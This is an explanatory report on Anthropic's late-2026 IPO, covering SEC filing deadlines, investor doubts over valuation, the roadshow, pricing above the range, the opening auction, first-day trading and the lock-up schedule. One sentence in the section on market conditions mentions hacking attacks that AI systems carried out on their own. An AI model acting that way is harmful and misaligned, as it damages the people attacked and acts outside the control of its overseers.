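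Trading could still begin before Thanksgiving if the plan slipped by between a few days and a little over a week, depending on how short a roadshow the banks would accept. The first postponement, in early September, had delayed the expected date of the prospectus by about three weeks. Another delay of that length would have moved the start of the roadshow to Monday 30 November, after Thanksgiving.

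### The market for new shares

At the start of October, Anthropic had some reason to expect trouble. Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, had postponed its listing. The average return on the year's new listings was also weak, and investors who have lost money on recent IPOs tend to ask for a lower price or stay away from the next one.

It is hard to say how much this mattered for Anthropic. An average across a year's listings includes many small companies that have little in common with a large AI developer, and a fund manager who would ignore most of them might still feel obliged to look at Anthropic. Free Press Journal reported that investor interest appeared strong and that some prospective buyers were considering a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. This is weak evidence of demand, because investors can discuss a valuation months before a sale without committing money.

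The offering's size also made it more vulnerable to a bad week in the market than a small company's listing, which can still go ahead if a few funds want the shares. If share prices fell sharply in the second week of November, the banks would probably want to wait for them to settle, but there was little time to do so before Thanksgiving.

Worry about AI's risks was a separate problem. APA wrote that it had lasted for weeks, since a series of hacking attacks that AI systems had carried out on their own. OpenAI had cited the debate over these risks as a reason to stay private for the rest of the year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "unfortunate moment" for an IPO because the company was working on safety problems. The quote is translated from Nieuws.nl's Dutch version.

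Anthropic was planning to sell its shares in the same climate. OpenAI had other reasons to wait, including its growing losses, so Altman's remarks do not show that investors would refuse to buy. But they did mean that Anthropic's managers would probably face the same questions at the investor day and throughout the roadshow. A new incident in October or early November could easily delay the offering by several days, even if demand eventually recovered.

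### The year-end fallback

If Anthropic did not start trading before Thanksgiving, it could try again from Monday 30 November. The sources expected a listing by the end of the year, which implied a second chance, but none of the retellings described how it would work. The dates below are again calculated from rules and customs.

The last practical day for pricing was around Wednesday 16 December. Trading would then begin on Thursday 17 December, leaving six trading days before Christmas, including a shortened session on the last day. An offering could go ahead a day or two later, but at greater risk.

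To price on 16 December after five working days of marketing, Anthropic had to start its roadshow by Thursday 10 December and file publicly by Wednesday 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. With ten working days of marketing, those deadlines were Thursday 3 December and Wednesday 18 November. The December fallback therefore left about four more weeks to publish the prospectus than the November plan did.

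Publishing the prospectus in late October kept both roadshow dates, 9 November and 30 November, open because the fifteen-day wait runs only once. If Anthropic decided in November that the market was too weak, it could start the roadshow on 30 November without waiting again. It would have to update the prospectus if something important changed, and the SEC staff might want to read the changes.

The expectation of a 2026 listing is more believable than the hope of trading before Thanksgiving because it leaves more room for delay. If marketing began three weeks after the planned start on 9 November, the company could still list comfortably in the first half of December. A six-week delay would be too long for a 2026 listing, because the roadshow would then begin on 21 December, in the week of Christmas.

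The limit in December came from custom. The September accounts remained usable until February, so the rules would have allowed Anthropic to price its shares on 30 December, if it could find enough buyers, or to wait until the second half of January.

Competition may have been another reason to finish the listing in 2026. Fortune asked Altman whether OpenAI might also stay private in 2027. According to APA, he said only that it would not list in 2026. Anthropic could therefore count on its main rival not listing before the end of December, but had no such assurance after that.

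## The public filing and the doubts of early November

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on the morning of Monday 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it intended to list its Class A shares, which carry one vote each, on the Nasdaq Global Select Market under the symbol ANT. It had not yet set the number of shares or the price range.

The prospectus contained no timetable either, so readers could not tell from it alone whether trading would start in November or January. On the cover, Anthropic wrote only that the sale would begin "as soon as practicable" after the registration statement took effect, and it left blank the date when the underwriters expected to deliver the shares. It also omitted the number of shares that some existing shareholders planned to sell alongside the company.

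Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and had to wait fifteen days before starting its roadshow. The earliest possible start was therefore Tuesday 10 November, which ruled out Monday the 9th but was still in the week that Bloomberg's sources had named. Within minutes of the announcement, Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the shares could begin trading before Thanksgiving.

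### The September accounts

The accounts in the first public version ran to 30 June, which was recent enough for a filing in October. They would be too old after 12 November, two days after the earliest date the roadshow could start.

Primack noted that Wall Street might ask for third-quarter results before trading began, not just the leaked ones. CNBC had reported on 15 October that revenue for the quarter was about $16.8 billion.

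Anthropic supplied the accounts on Monday 2 November, a week after the first filing. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had blanks for the number of shares and the price range. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), the company had replaced the half-year accounts with accounts for the nine months to 30 September. It had also added the third quarter to its quarterly tables and rewritten its discussion of the results. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, slightly above the leaked figure.

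A note to the new accounts gives 2 November as the day they were ready to be issued. Anthropic therefore published them as soon as they were finished, 33 days after the quarter ended. The amendment containing them made a listing on 19 November possible, because by then the company could no longer rely on the June accounts.

Filing in two steps saved Anthropic a week. If it had waited to file the whole prospectus until the September accounts were ready, the fifteen days would have run from 2 November, and the roadshow could not have begun before Tuesday 17 November. Even with only five working days of marketing, trading would have started on Tuesday 24 November, two days before Thanksgiving. But filing in two steps gave investors only eight days with the third-quarter figures before the roadshow.

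According to Rijo, a first amendment usually either answers comments from the SEC staff or updates the accounts. This one updated the accounts. It may also have answered some comments, which will become clear when the staff releases its letters. Any comments left unresolved were not serious enough to stop the roadshow eight days later.

Anthropic added the number of shares and the price range in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on the day the roadshow began.

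| Date filed | Version | Latest accounts | Number of shares and price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Form S-1 | 30 June | blank |
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | 30 September | blank |
| 10 November | Amendment No. 2 | 30 September | given |

### The missing October figure

Amendment No. 1 also left a blank for Anthropic's run-rate (annualised) revenue as of 31 October, which investors noticed more than the blanks on the cover. The omission was probably innocent. The 31st was a Saturday and the company filed the amendment on the next working day, so it may not have had the number yet.

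Investors wanted it because Anthropic's growth had slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising by about 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% in three months is still exceptionally fast, but the company's valuation depended on how long such growth would last.

The quarterly total also did not show how fast Anthropic was growing by the end of the summer. At the run rate it had reached by the end of July, sales for the whole quarter would have been a little over $16 billion, and the actual figure was only about 4% higher. Much of the quarter's growth had therefore probably happened by then. This comparison is rough, because companies calculate run rates in different ways, but on 2 November it was a reason to wonder about growth in August and September.

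A figure for the end of October would have helped answer that. October was also the first full month in which Claude competed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The registration statement could not have included the October revenue figure before 10 November, because Anthropic filed no amendment between the first and the second. The company could hardly have left the space blank any longer. The SEC's Rule 430 lets a company omit the price, and details that depend on it, from the prospectus it gives investors before the sale. October revenue does not depend on the price, so Anthropic almost certainly had to fill in the number or delete the line by the start of the roadshow. Investors did not have the figure in the first week of November, when they were forming their views of the offering.

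### Two days of falling AI shares

Americans voted on Tuesday 3 November, and AI shares fell for the next two days. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) called this the sharpest sell-off in technology shares in a year. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*, Thursday's losses took $2.5 trillion off the value of the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index of most of the shares on the exchange Anthropic was about to join.

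Voters in many states had backed limits on building data centres, which AI companies need to train and run their models. Anthropic was heavily exposed to any such limits. On 2 November it had disclosed commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. If new restrictions delayed data centres or made them more expensive, the company might have to pay more for computing power or turn customers away.

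By moving to November, Anthropic had given up the chance to complete its sale before the vote. Its fifteen-day wait now included the worst week for technology shares in months.

By Thursday, people on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley were asking whether the offering would go ahead. Four people familiar with investor discussions told Reuters that potential investors doubted the roadshow could start the following week in time for a November listing. The investors also wanted a lower valuation before committing, and some saw the recently discussed $1.5 trillion as the high end of what they expected. Anthropic declined to comment.

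A disagreement about price can delay the start of a roadshow. If the underwriters publish a price range that investors consider too high, they may get too few orders and have to lower the range publicly, which makes other investors nervous. It is often safer for them to wait until they are fairly sure the range will attract enough buyers.

金融界's *Anthropic下周路演遭疑* (2026), published at 1.30 p.m. on Friday in Beijing (12.30 a.m. in New York), gave a harsher account than Reuters had. It said institutions had told Anthropic on 5 November that $1.5 trillion was the most they could accept. Reuters had reported only that some investors thought the figure was high.

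Investors had begun to press for a lower valuation well before the election. On 15 October, the day after Anthropic's investor day, *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* (Vinn and Sen, 2026) reported that some current and prospective investors were considering a lower valuation. It cited four people familiar with the matter and described wider concern about the cost of financing AI. By the day of the public filing, investors expected the company to seek between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August, according to *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (The Irish Times, 2026). The sell-off therefore strengthened an existing demand for a lower valuation, and it also raised doubt about the listing date.

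### Whether to wait

Free Press Journal relayed that the Wall Street Journal had spoken to three prospective investors who wanted a lower valuation, one of whom suggested about $1 trillion. The clearest call for a delay came from one prospective investor, who doubted that institutions would buy more AI shares after such losses and suggested postponing the offering. Another proposed going ahead but raising about $80 billion, rather than the $100 billion Anthropic was reportedly aiming for. The people who spoke to Reuters described doubts about the timetable but did not ask for a delay.

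Prospective buyers also had an interest in sounding doubtful. Anthropic would be more likely to lower the price if it believed the offering was in danger, and investors lost nothing by voicing doubts anonymously. The Reuters report is good evidence that investors were pressing for better terms, but weaker evidence that the roadshow was close to being called off, since Reuters did not describe any of the four people as speaking for Anthropic or its banks.

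Still, Anthropic had reasonable grounds to wait. Share prices might recover within a few weeks, and by then investors would have the October figure. Reuters also mentioned geopolitical uncertainty, which was making the outlook for new listings in general less clear. The rules allowed a delay, and a listing in the first half of December was still possible.

Anthropic could also afford to delay the listing by a few weeks. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Free Press Journal described the whole amount as cash, which makes the company look slightly richer than it was.

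The people who spoke to Reuters, however, thought Anthropic might have to offer a bigger discount because investors knew it needed capital, given its quarterly losses and large commitments to partners. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but according to Nolan, most of this was an accounting charge linked to the rising value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million. The spending commitments were a more serious problem, since most of them fall due within five years, according to 金融界. They were a reason not to delay the listing for long, but they hardly required it to happen in November.

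The main argument for going ahead was that postponing the offering would probably increase concern about the health of the whole AI industry. Reuters made this assessment itself and did not attribute it to anyone at Anthropic, but the argument was strong by November. When the company changed its plans in September, it had published no prospectus and could treat the reports as speculation. After 26 October, anyone could count the fifteen days and see that a delay was the company's choice. Investors would probably have concluded that the banks could not find enough buyers, and they might have asked for an even lower price in December.

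OpenAI's fundraising was another reason not to wait. The Journal reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted from private investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of $1.4 trillion. This was a bad sign for demand, since even a leading AI company was struggling to raise money at the price it wanted. A delay until December would also have given OpenAI more time to complete the round, which had worried some of Anthropic's investors in September.

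### The decision

Anthropic's executives and advisers had apparently not decided on the plans by Friday 6 November, when Free Press Journal reported that they were expected to review them shortly. The company filed its second amendment and started the roadshow on Tuesday 10 November, so they must have decided between Friday and Monday.

Anthropic began the roadshow on the first day the fifteen-day rule allowed, so the doubts of the previous week did not delay it. With a five-day roadshow, it could have waited until Friday 13 November and still listed before Thanksgiving week. That would have given it three more days to watch the market and let investors digest the October figure.

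The investors' doubts may have affected the terms. *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* (Morrow and Gold, 2026) reports that the price range implied a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. This was below the $1.5 trillion that some investors had resisted but far above the $1 trillion that one had suggested. At the top of the range, the 825 million shares on offer would raise about $64 billion before any overallotment, well below the reported target of $100 billion and also below the $80 billion that one investor had proposed as a compromise.

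It is not certain that Anthropic lowered its ambitions because of the sell-off. It had never published the $1.5 trillion or $100 billion figures, and expectations had been falling since August. But the terms fit what investors had been asking for. One had told the Journal they hoped Anthropic would have more than $200 billion after the listing. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in September, and even at the bottom of the range, its share of the proceeds would bring the total slightly above $200 billion, before fees and the autumn's spending.

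The market was no calmer after Anthropic lowered its price. A week into the roadshow, ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026) described it as "a shaky moment" for AI companies.

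## Roadshow, pricing and first day of trading

### The withdrawn terms

At 11.17 p.m. New York time on Monday 9 November, a few hours before the roadshow, Business Standard reported in *Anthropic IPO* (2026) that Anthropic had sent bankers the wrong terms. Anthropic had emailed them a copy of its coming filing, which showed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, or up to $69.3 billion. A second email said that the pricing details were inaccurate and that an updated filing would follow. According to the article, Reuters reviewed the emails.

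Anthropic published the correct terms about seven hours later. Its roadshow announcement, timestamped 6.32 a.m. on Tuesday, gave 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The earlier figures had the correct minimum price, but the maximum price was $2 too high and the number of shares 42 million too high, which overstated the maximum proceeds by about $5 billion.

Nobody has explained the mistake publicly. Two separate figures were wrong, so a typing error is unlikely. The bankers may have received an earlier version of the terms that Anthropic and the underwriters had since lowered. That would fit a Bloomberg report, cited by Business Standard, that potential investors had been discussing a valuation of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion in the previous days.

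The error did not delay the roadshow. Anthropic had not yet filed the wrong figures with the SEC, so it did not have to lower a published range.

### The terms of 10 November

Anthropic offered 801,351,354 of the 825 million shares, and existing holders offered the other 23,648,646. The underwriters would have 30 days to buy up to 123.75 million more from the company, equal to 15% of the offering, which is the usual maximum.

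According to *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* (Deutscher, 2026), the sellers were Anthropic's seven co-founders, who stood to receive $250 million each. This explains the odd number of shares, since one-seventh of the total is 3,378,378 shares, worth almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range.

Before the roadshow began, seven of Anthropic's suppliers had also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the IPO. They were Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They would pay the IPO price, so a higher price would get them fewer shares.

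### Six days of marketing

The roadshow ran from Tuesday 10 November to Tuesday 17 November. Six working days is fairly short, but many large institutions had already heard the presentation at the earlier meetings.

Anthropic also made a roadshow video. An SEC rule exempts a company listing for the first time from filing its recorded presentations if it makes at least one version freely available to everyone, so most companies publish one. In Anthropic's video, Dario Amodei said the company could help create "an age of miracles" if it did its work right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that Anthropic had to manage the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business.

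The meetings are private. A company's managers usually see the largest funds one at a time and smaller ones in groups, and the underwriters' sales staff call afterwards to ask for orders. Investors also had forecasts from the banks' analysts. Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic's revenue to be about $52 billion in 2026 and more than ten times that by 2030, according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cites. On the day the roadshow began, Anthropic released three new workplace products, which its managers could then show investors.

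*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, meaning private individuals. In most American IPOs, individuals get a much smaller portion. They order through a brokerage that has received some of the shares, and often get fewer than they asked for. If the 20% limit applied to the final size of Anthropic's offering, retail investors could have bought as many as 196 million shares for about $16.3 billion.

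The market was poor for nearly the whole roadshow. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 25% on Wednesday 11 November after encouraging results and fell 7% the next day. Nvidia's shares fell 4% on Monday 16 November, and ABC News noted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down for a third day in a row. The index kept falling every day until Anthropic's debut.

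Huang's resignation was awkward for the offering because Nvidia was a supplier and had also agreed to buy an estimated $10 billion of the private placement. Nothing suggests that Nvidia tried to back out, and all seven suppliers eventually paid.

Companies have postponed IPOs at this stage in similar conditions. The ticket seller StubHub and the payments company Klarna did so in April 2025, when new American tariffs disrupted the market, and the Australian data centre company Firmus called off its listing in October 2026. But ABC News also gave reasons for Anthropic to hurry. Demand for new shares can vanish quickly, as it did when the number of companies listing in the United States fell from nearly 400 in 2021 to 71 in 2022. Borrowing, the main alternative, had become more expensive. The Democrats who had promised during the campaign to restrict the AI industry would not take office until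 January.

These arguments favoured selling before the end of the year but did not require a sale that week. By 17 November, however, good orders had given Anthropic a more immediate reason to go ahead.

### The order books close

*Anthropic-IPO* (2026), an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, reported on Tuesday 17 November that the underwriters planned to stop taking orders after the stock market closed that day. It said enormous demand would probably push the price above the planned range.

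Underwriters often accept orders until a few hours before they set the price. Anthropic's underwriters stopped taking orders the evening before pricing, which gave them a full day to decide how many shares to give each institution, how many to send to brokerages for individual investors, and which buyers were likely to keep the stock.

A full order book can overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more shares than they want. The more popular an offering seems, the more they exaggerate. Underwriters therefore pay attention to the highest price each investor will accept. The best evidence of real demand for Anthropic is that investors paid more than the top of the price range, and bought more shares than the company had first offered, while the market was falling.

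The final price also makes the doubts that some investors had on 5 and 6 November look partly like bargaining. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, the valuation those investors had resisted, according to an Axios estimate cited by Inquisitr that counts all the shares the company might have to issue. A modest price range may have helped to bring them in. Once enough of them had placed orders, the underwriters could raise the price with much less risk than if they had asked for $1.5 trillion at the start.

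### Pricing: $83 a share

On Wednesday 18 November Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, $5 above the top of the range. Compton (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, first reported the price just after 5 p.m., about an hour after the market closed, citing an unnamed source. Anthropic confirmed it that evening.

The next day CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the company had raised $81.3 billion. That is more than the terms of 10 November would raise. Selling 825 million shares at $83 would bring in $68.5 billion, or $78.7 billion if the underwriters used their full option.

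This is because Anthropic had also increased the number of shares. The pricing notice and the final prospectus both list 980 million shares, which at $83 each comes to $81.34 billion. The company sold all 155 million extra shares, while the co-founders sold the same number as before and received about $280 million each instead of $250 million. The underwriters' option, which is not included in the $81.3 billion, grew to 147 million shares, still 15% of the offering.

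| | Withdrawn terms, 9 November | Official terms, 10 November | Final terms, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares offered | about 867 million | 825 million | 980 million |
| Sold by Anthropic | not given | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 |
| Sold by the co-founders | not given | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 |
| Underwriters' option | not given | 123.75 million | 147 million |
| Price per share | $70 to $80 | $70 to $78 | $83 |
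| Proceeds without the option | up to $69.3 billion | up to $64.35 billion | $81.34 billion |
| Proceeds with the full option | not given | up to $74.0 billion | $93.5 billion |

A company cannot sell shares that it has not registered, so an increase on the last evening could have delayed the offering. SEC Rule 462(b) avoids this by letting a company register extra shares for the same offering in a short additional filing that takes effect on submission. Anthropic made such a filing on 18 November, according to its closing notice of 20 November (Anthropic (2026)).

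The rule limits the value of the extra shares to 20% of the maximum value in the original registration. On the terms of 10 November, that maximum was $74.0 billion (948.75 million shares, including the option, at $78), so the limit was $14.80 billion. The final terms added 178.25 million shares, including the larger option, worth $14.79 billion at $83 each.

Anthropic and its underwriters almost certainly chose 980 million shares because it was the largest round number the rule allowed at $83. They may well have had orders for more. To sell more at that price, Anthropic would have had to amend its main registration statement before it took effect, and the SEC staff might have wanted time to read the amendment. With eight days left until Thanksgiving, the company had little reason to risk a delay.

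### Why trading began at midday

Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, rang Nasdaq's opening bell with staff on Thursday 19 November. General trading began at 9.30 a.m., but nobody could yet trade Anthropic's shares on the exchange. The first trade came just before noon, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

Nasdaq opens a new stock with an auction, which it calls the IPO cross, because the stock has no closing price from the previous day. Established stocks have one, so they can open at 9.30. Selected investors had paid the underwriters $83 a share, but many people who had received no shares were willing to pay more.

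During the morning, brokers send in orders to buy and sell, and can change or cancel them, but no shares change hands yet. Nasdaq's computers repeatedly calculate the price at which the stock would open if the auction ended at that moment, and publish it with the number of shares that would trade and the number of orders left over. The opening price is the one at which the most shares can change hands. If several prices give the same number, the stock opens at the one that leaves the smallest surplus of buyers or sellers.

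An example with invented figures shows how this works:

| Possible price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that holders would sell | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | 160 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| $110 | 120 million | 120 million | 120 million |
| $115 | 90 million | 150 million | 90 million |

Here the stock would open at $110. Everyone whose order matches pays or receives that price, including buyers who had offered $115.

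The auction has no fixed end. One of the lead underwriters watches the published price and tells Nasdaq when the stock is ready to trade, usually once the price has stopped moving much. Nasdaq shows the underwriter the expected opening price and asks for approval. Nasdaq's computers then check whether the price has jumped in the last moments, and if it has, the auction continues.

Opening the stock takes hours in a very large offering, mainly because sellers are slow to appear. Most of those who could sell on the first morning had bought in the IPO and had only just learned how many shares they had received. Many wanted to see the indicated price before deciding whether to sell. Buyers also adjust their bids as the indicated price moves. If an underwriter opened the stock at 9.45, with few sellers present, the price would probably start very high and then fall steeply.

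### From $111.50 to $97.17

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price. Prices on grey markets, where people bet on a share's value before it is listed, had implied a 27% rise, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

About $15 billion worth of shares traded in the first minute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the opening price, that is about 135 million shares, or roughly one in seven of those sold in the IPO, though some may have been traded more than once. Many investors who had paid $83 the night before were evidently selling at a profit.

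The price soon fell, despite the long wait for it to settle:

| New York time, 19 November | Price |
|---|---|
| Just before noon (first trade) | $111.50 |
| Highest price of the day | $114.99 |
| Around noon | about $107 |
| About 30 minutes after the first trade | about $97 |
| 2.20 p.m. | about $95 |
| 4 p.m. (close) | $97.17 |
| After-hours trading | $92.60 |

The stock closed 17% above the IPO price. Anyone who had bought at the opening trade was down 13% by then.

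The rest of the market fell too. The Nasdaq Composite ended 2.25% lower after rising by more than 1% earlier in the day, and the S&P 500 lost 2.02%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributed this mainly to fear that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again in December. Worries about AI added to the decline. AMD dropped about 7.7% after the research firm Hunterbrook said that an affiliated fund was betting against AMD's shares, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026). Nvidia lost 3.3%, bringing its fall since the start of November to 28%, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 2%대 급락...앤트로픽 상장에도 AI 매도세 확산*.

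The general market decline explains only a small part of the fall in Anthropic's shares. The Nasdaq Composite swung by a little over three percentage points during the day, while Anthropic lost 13% between its first trade and the close, most of it within half an hour. The opening price was probably too high. It reflected the orders of people who badly wanted the stock that morning, and there were too few of them to sustain that price once more holders began to sell.

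Xinhua counted the day as the S&P 500's sixth loss in a row, its longest run since April 2024. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) counted five. Six is more likely, because Monday's loss was already the third. If so, the index fell on every trading day from 12 November, the third day of the roadshow, until the debut.

Reports of the company's value that day are hard to compare because they appear to count different shares. Several outlets said it was worth more than $2 trillion at the open, including shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave the value at the close, apparently counting only existing shares. On the wider count, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close, so the share price had not fallen by a third, as the two reported figures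 might suggest.

The first-day gain is also a rough measure of what Anthropic and its co-founders gave up by selling at $83. At the closing price, the 980 million shares were worth $13.9 billion more than investors had paid for them. Some discount is normal because investors want a reward for buying an untested stock, and the underwriters could not know on Wednesday evening how the shares would trade on Thursday.

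### Larger than SpaceX's listing

SpaceX had set the IPO record in June 2026 by raising $75 billion, and the total rose to $86.25 billion when its underwriters bought additional shares. Anthropic's $81.3 billion fell between these two figures, so whether it was a record depended on which one journalists used. CBS News compared it with the $75 billion and called it the largest IPO in history, while EconoTimes placed it below SpaceX's completed deal in a headline.

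The second comparison excludes the underwriters' option to buy extra shares from Anthropic's offering but includes it in SpaceX's. Anthropic's offering was about 8% larger than SpaceX's, whether the option is counted for both or for neither. Anthropic's underwriters had exercised their option in full by the time the sale closed on 20 November, so the totals that include it are also comparable.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
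|---|---|---|
| Raised without the option | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Raised with the full option | $86.25 billion | $93.5 billion |
| First trade, compared with the IPO price | 11% higher | 34% higher |
| First close, compared with the IPO price | 19% higher | 17% higher |

Constantin gave an even larger figure of $107.3 billion, which adds the suppliers' $26 billion to the IPO without the option. Anthropic's figure in its closing notice was $119.5 billion because it also included the option. Both are correct totals for the money that changed hands, but the suppliers bought their shares privately, so neither figure belongs in a ranking of public offerings.

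## Deadlines that run after the listing

Anthropic's listing started a second calendar, which runs well into 2027. SEC rules and market custom fix some of the dates, and contracts that shareholders signed before the sale fix the others. This is how the calendar stood on Sunday 6 December 2026:

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic files the final prospectus; staff may sell their first shares | past |
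| 20 November | The sale closes, with the underwriters' option used in full | past |
| 28 November | Minimum wait for the underwriters' analysts ends | past |
| 14 December | Those analysts customarily begin to publish | to come |
| 15 December | Second lock-up release | to come |
| 17 December | SEC staff may begin to release its letters to Anthropic | to come |
| 21 December | Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index | to come |
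| 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Three more lock-up releases | to come |
| By 31 March | Annual report for 2026, with a larger release after the results | to come |
| By 17 May | Report on the first quarter of 2027 | to come |

### Settlement and closing

The underwriters promised on 18 November to buy the shares but paid only at the closing on Friday 20 November. SEC rules gave Anthropic until Friday to file the final prospectus, which contains the price, but it filed at 6.05 a.m. on Thursday, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

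The closing depended on what Anthropic called "customary closing conditions". These usually include legal opinions, a certificate from the company's officers that nothing important has gone wrong, and a second comfort letter from the auditors. If any condition had not been met, the underwriters could have refused to pay, even though the stock had already traded for a day. Underwriters almost never refuse, partly because it would mean people had been trading shares that the company had not issued.

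Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees. The seven suppliers paid for their private placement on the same day and received 313,253,007 non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic did not register that sale with the SEC, so under the SEC's Rule 144 the suppliers generally have to wait six months, until 20 May 2027, to resell the shares on the exchange, unless Anthropic registers the resale earlier.

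### How the underwriters used their option

The overallotment option helps underwriters steady the price of a new stock. They sell investors more shares than the main offering contains and owe the difference. Anthropic's underwriters owed 147 million shares this way and had 30 days, until 18 December, to choose where to get them.

If the stock falls below the offering price, underwriters can buy the missing shares on the exchange, which earns them a profit and supports the price. If the stock rises, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they use the option to buy the shares from the company at the offering price, less their usual discount. Underwriters may also post an open bid to support a falling stock, but under the SEC's Regulation M, they cannot bid above the offering price.

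Anthropic announced on Friday morning, before the second day of trading began, that its underwriters had used their whole option to buy 147 million shares at $83. The choice was easy by then, because the same shares would have cost about $2.1 billion more at Thursday's closing price.

The underwriters might have chosen differently four days later, on Tuesday 24 November, when the stock closed at $81.91, below the offering price, according to Novaknown. Underwriters who still owe shares can buy them at the lower price, which can slow the fall. Anthropic's underwriters no longer owed any, unless they had sold more shares than the option covered, as underwriters sometimes do.

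Their buying probably wouldn't have changed much. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, almost six times the size of the option. The stock also recovered without that help, closing at $121.04 on Thursday 3 December, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), a machine-written summary. That was a rise of 48% in six trading days.

### When the banks' analysts can publish

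Banks that sell a new stock have an interest in praising it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, therefore makes their analysts wait at least ten days after an IPO before they publish research on the company. For Anthropic, that period ended on Saturday 28 November.

Most underwriting banks, by custom, wait 25 days before publishing their analysts' first reports. The period comes from an SEC rule that requires dealers to make the prospectus available to buyers for the first 25 days after an offering like this one. The 25th day after 18 November is Sunday 13 December, so the first reports are likely on Monday 14 December. Analysts at underwriting banks tend to start with favourable ratings, and investors usually take that into account.

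Analysts at firms that did not manage the offering do not have to wait. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that Needham, an American investment bank, rated Anthropic a "buy" on the first day of trading, with a price target of $150. Dina describes Needham as outside the deal, and it is not among the 22 managing banks named in Anthropic's closing notice. Anthropic received five "buy" ratings that day, with an average target of about $116, while Seaport Global began coverage with neither a rating nor a target.

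### The lock-up

A lock-up stops existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing, so that their shares do not flood the market. Anthropic's covers about 15.5 billion shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. That is more than the 13.4 billion shares that exist now, because it includes shares that Anthropic may issue later under stock options, staff share awards and convertible notes. Some holders signed lock-up agreements with the underwriters. Others are bound by "market standoff" clauses, which are common in contracts that grant shares to staff and early investors.

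The first release of locked-up shares came on the first day of trading. From then on, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares between them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that this limit was 10% of the group's locked-up shares, which implies that the group held a little over 3 billion.

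The next four releases fall on Tuesdays, 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date of 18 November. The one after that comes on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. If the company reported after the market closed on a Tuesday, holders could sell from Thursday. Further releases follow later results until holders can sell all their shares. EconoTimes notes that the dated releases are subject to caps and conditions, but neither it nor MarketWatch mentions a share price that the stock must reach first.

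Dina reports that staff could sell 10% on the first day, so an employee who held 1,000 locked-up shares on 18 November could sell 100. The later figures are only illustrative. MarketWatch gives totals rather than each person's portion, so these figures assume that each release is spread evenly over all 15.5 billion shares.

| Date | Total released | Employee's shares released | Employee's running total |
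|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 (past) | up to 315 million | 100 | 100 |
| 15 December | up to 303 million | about 20 | 120 |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million | about 20 | 140 |
| 19 January | up to 353 million | about 23 | 163 |
| 2 February | up to 353 million | about 23 | 186 |
| After the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion | about 110 | 296 |
| After later results | the rest | about 704 | 1,000 |

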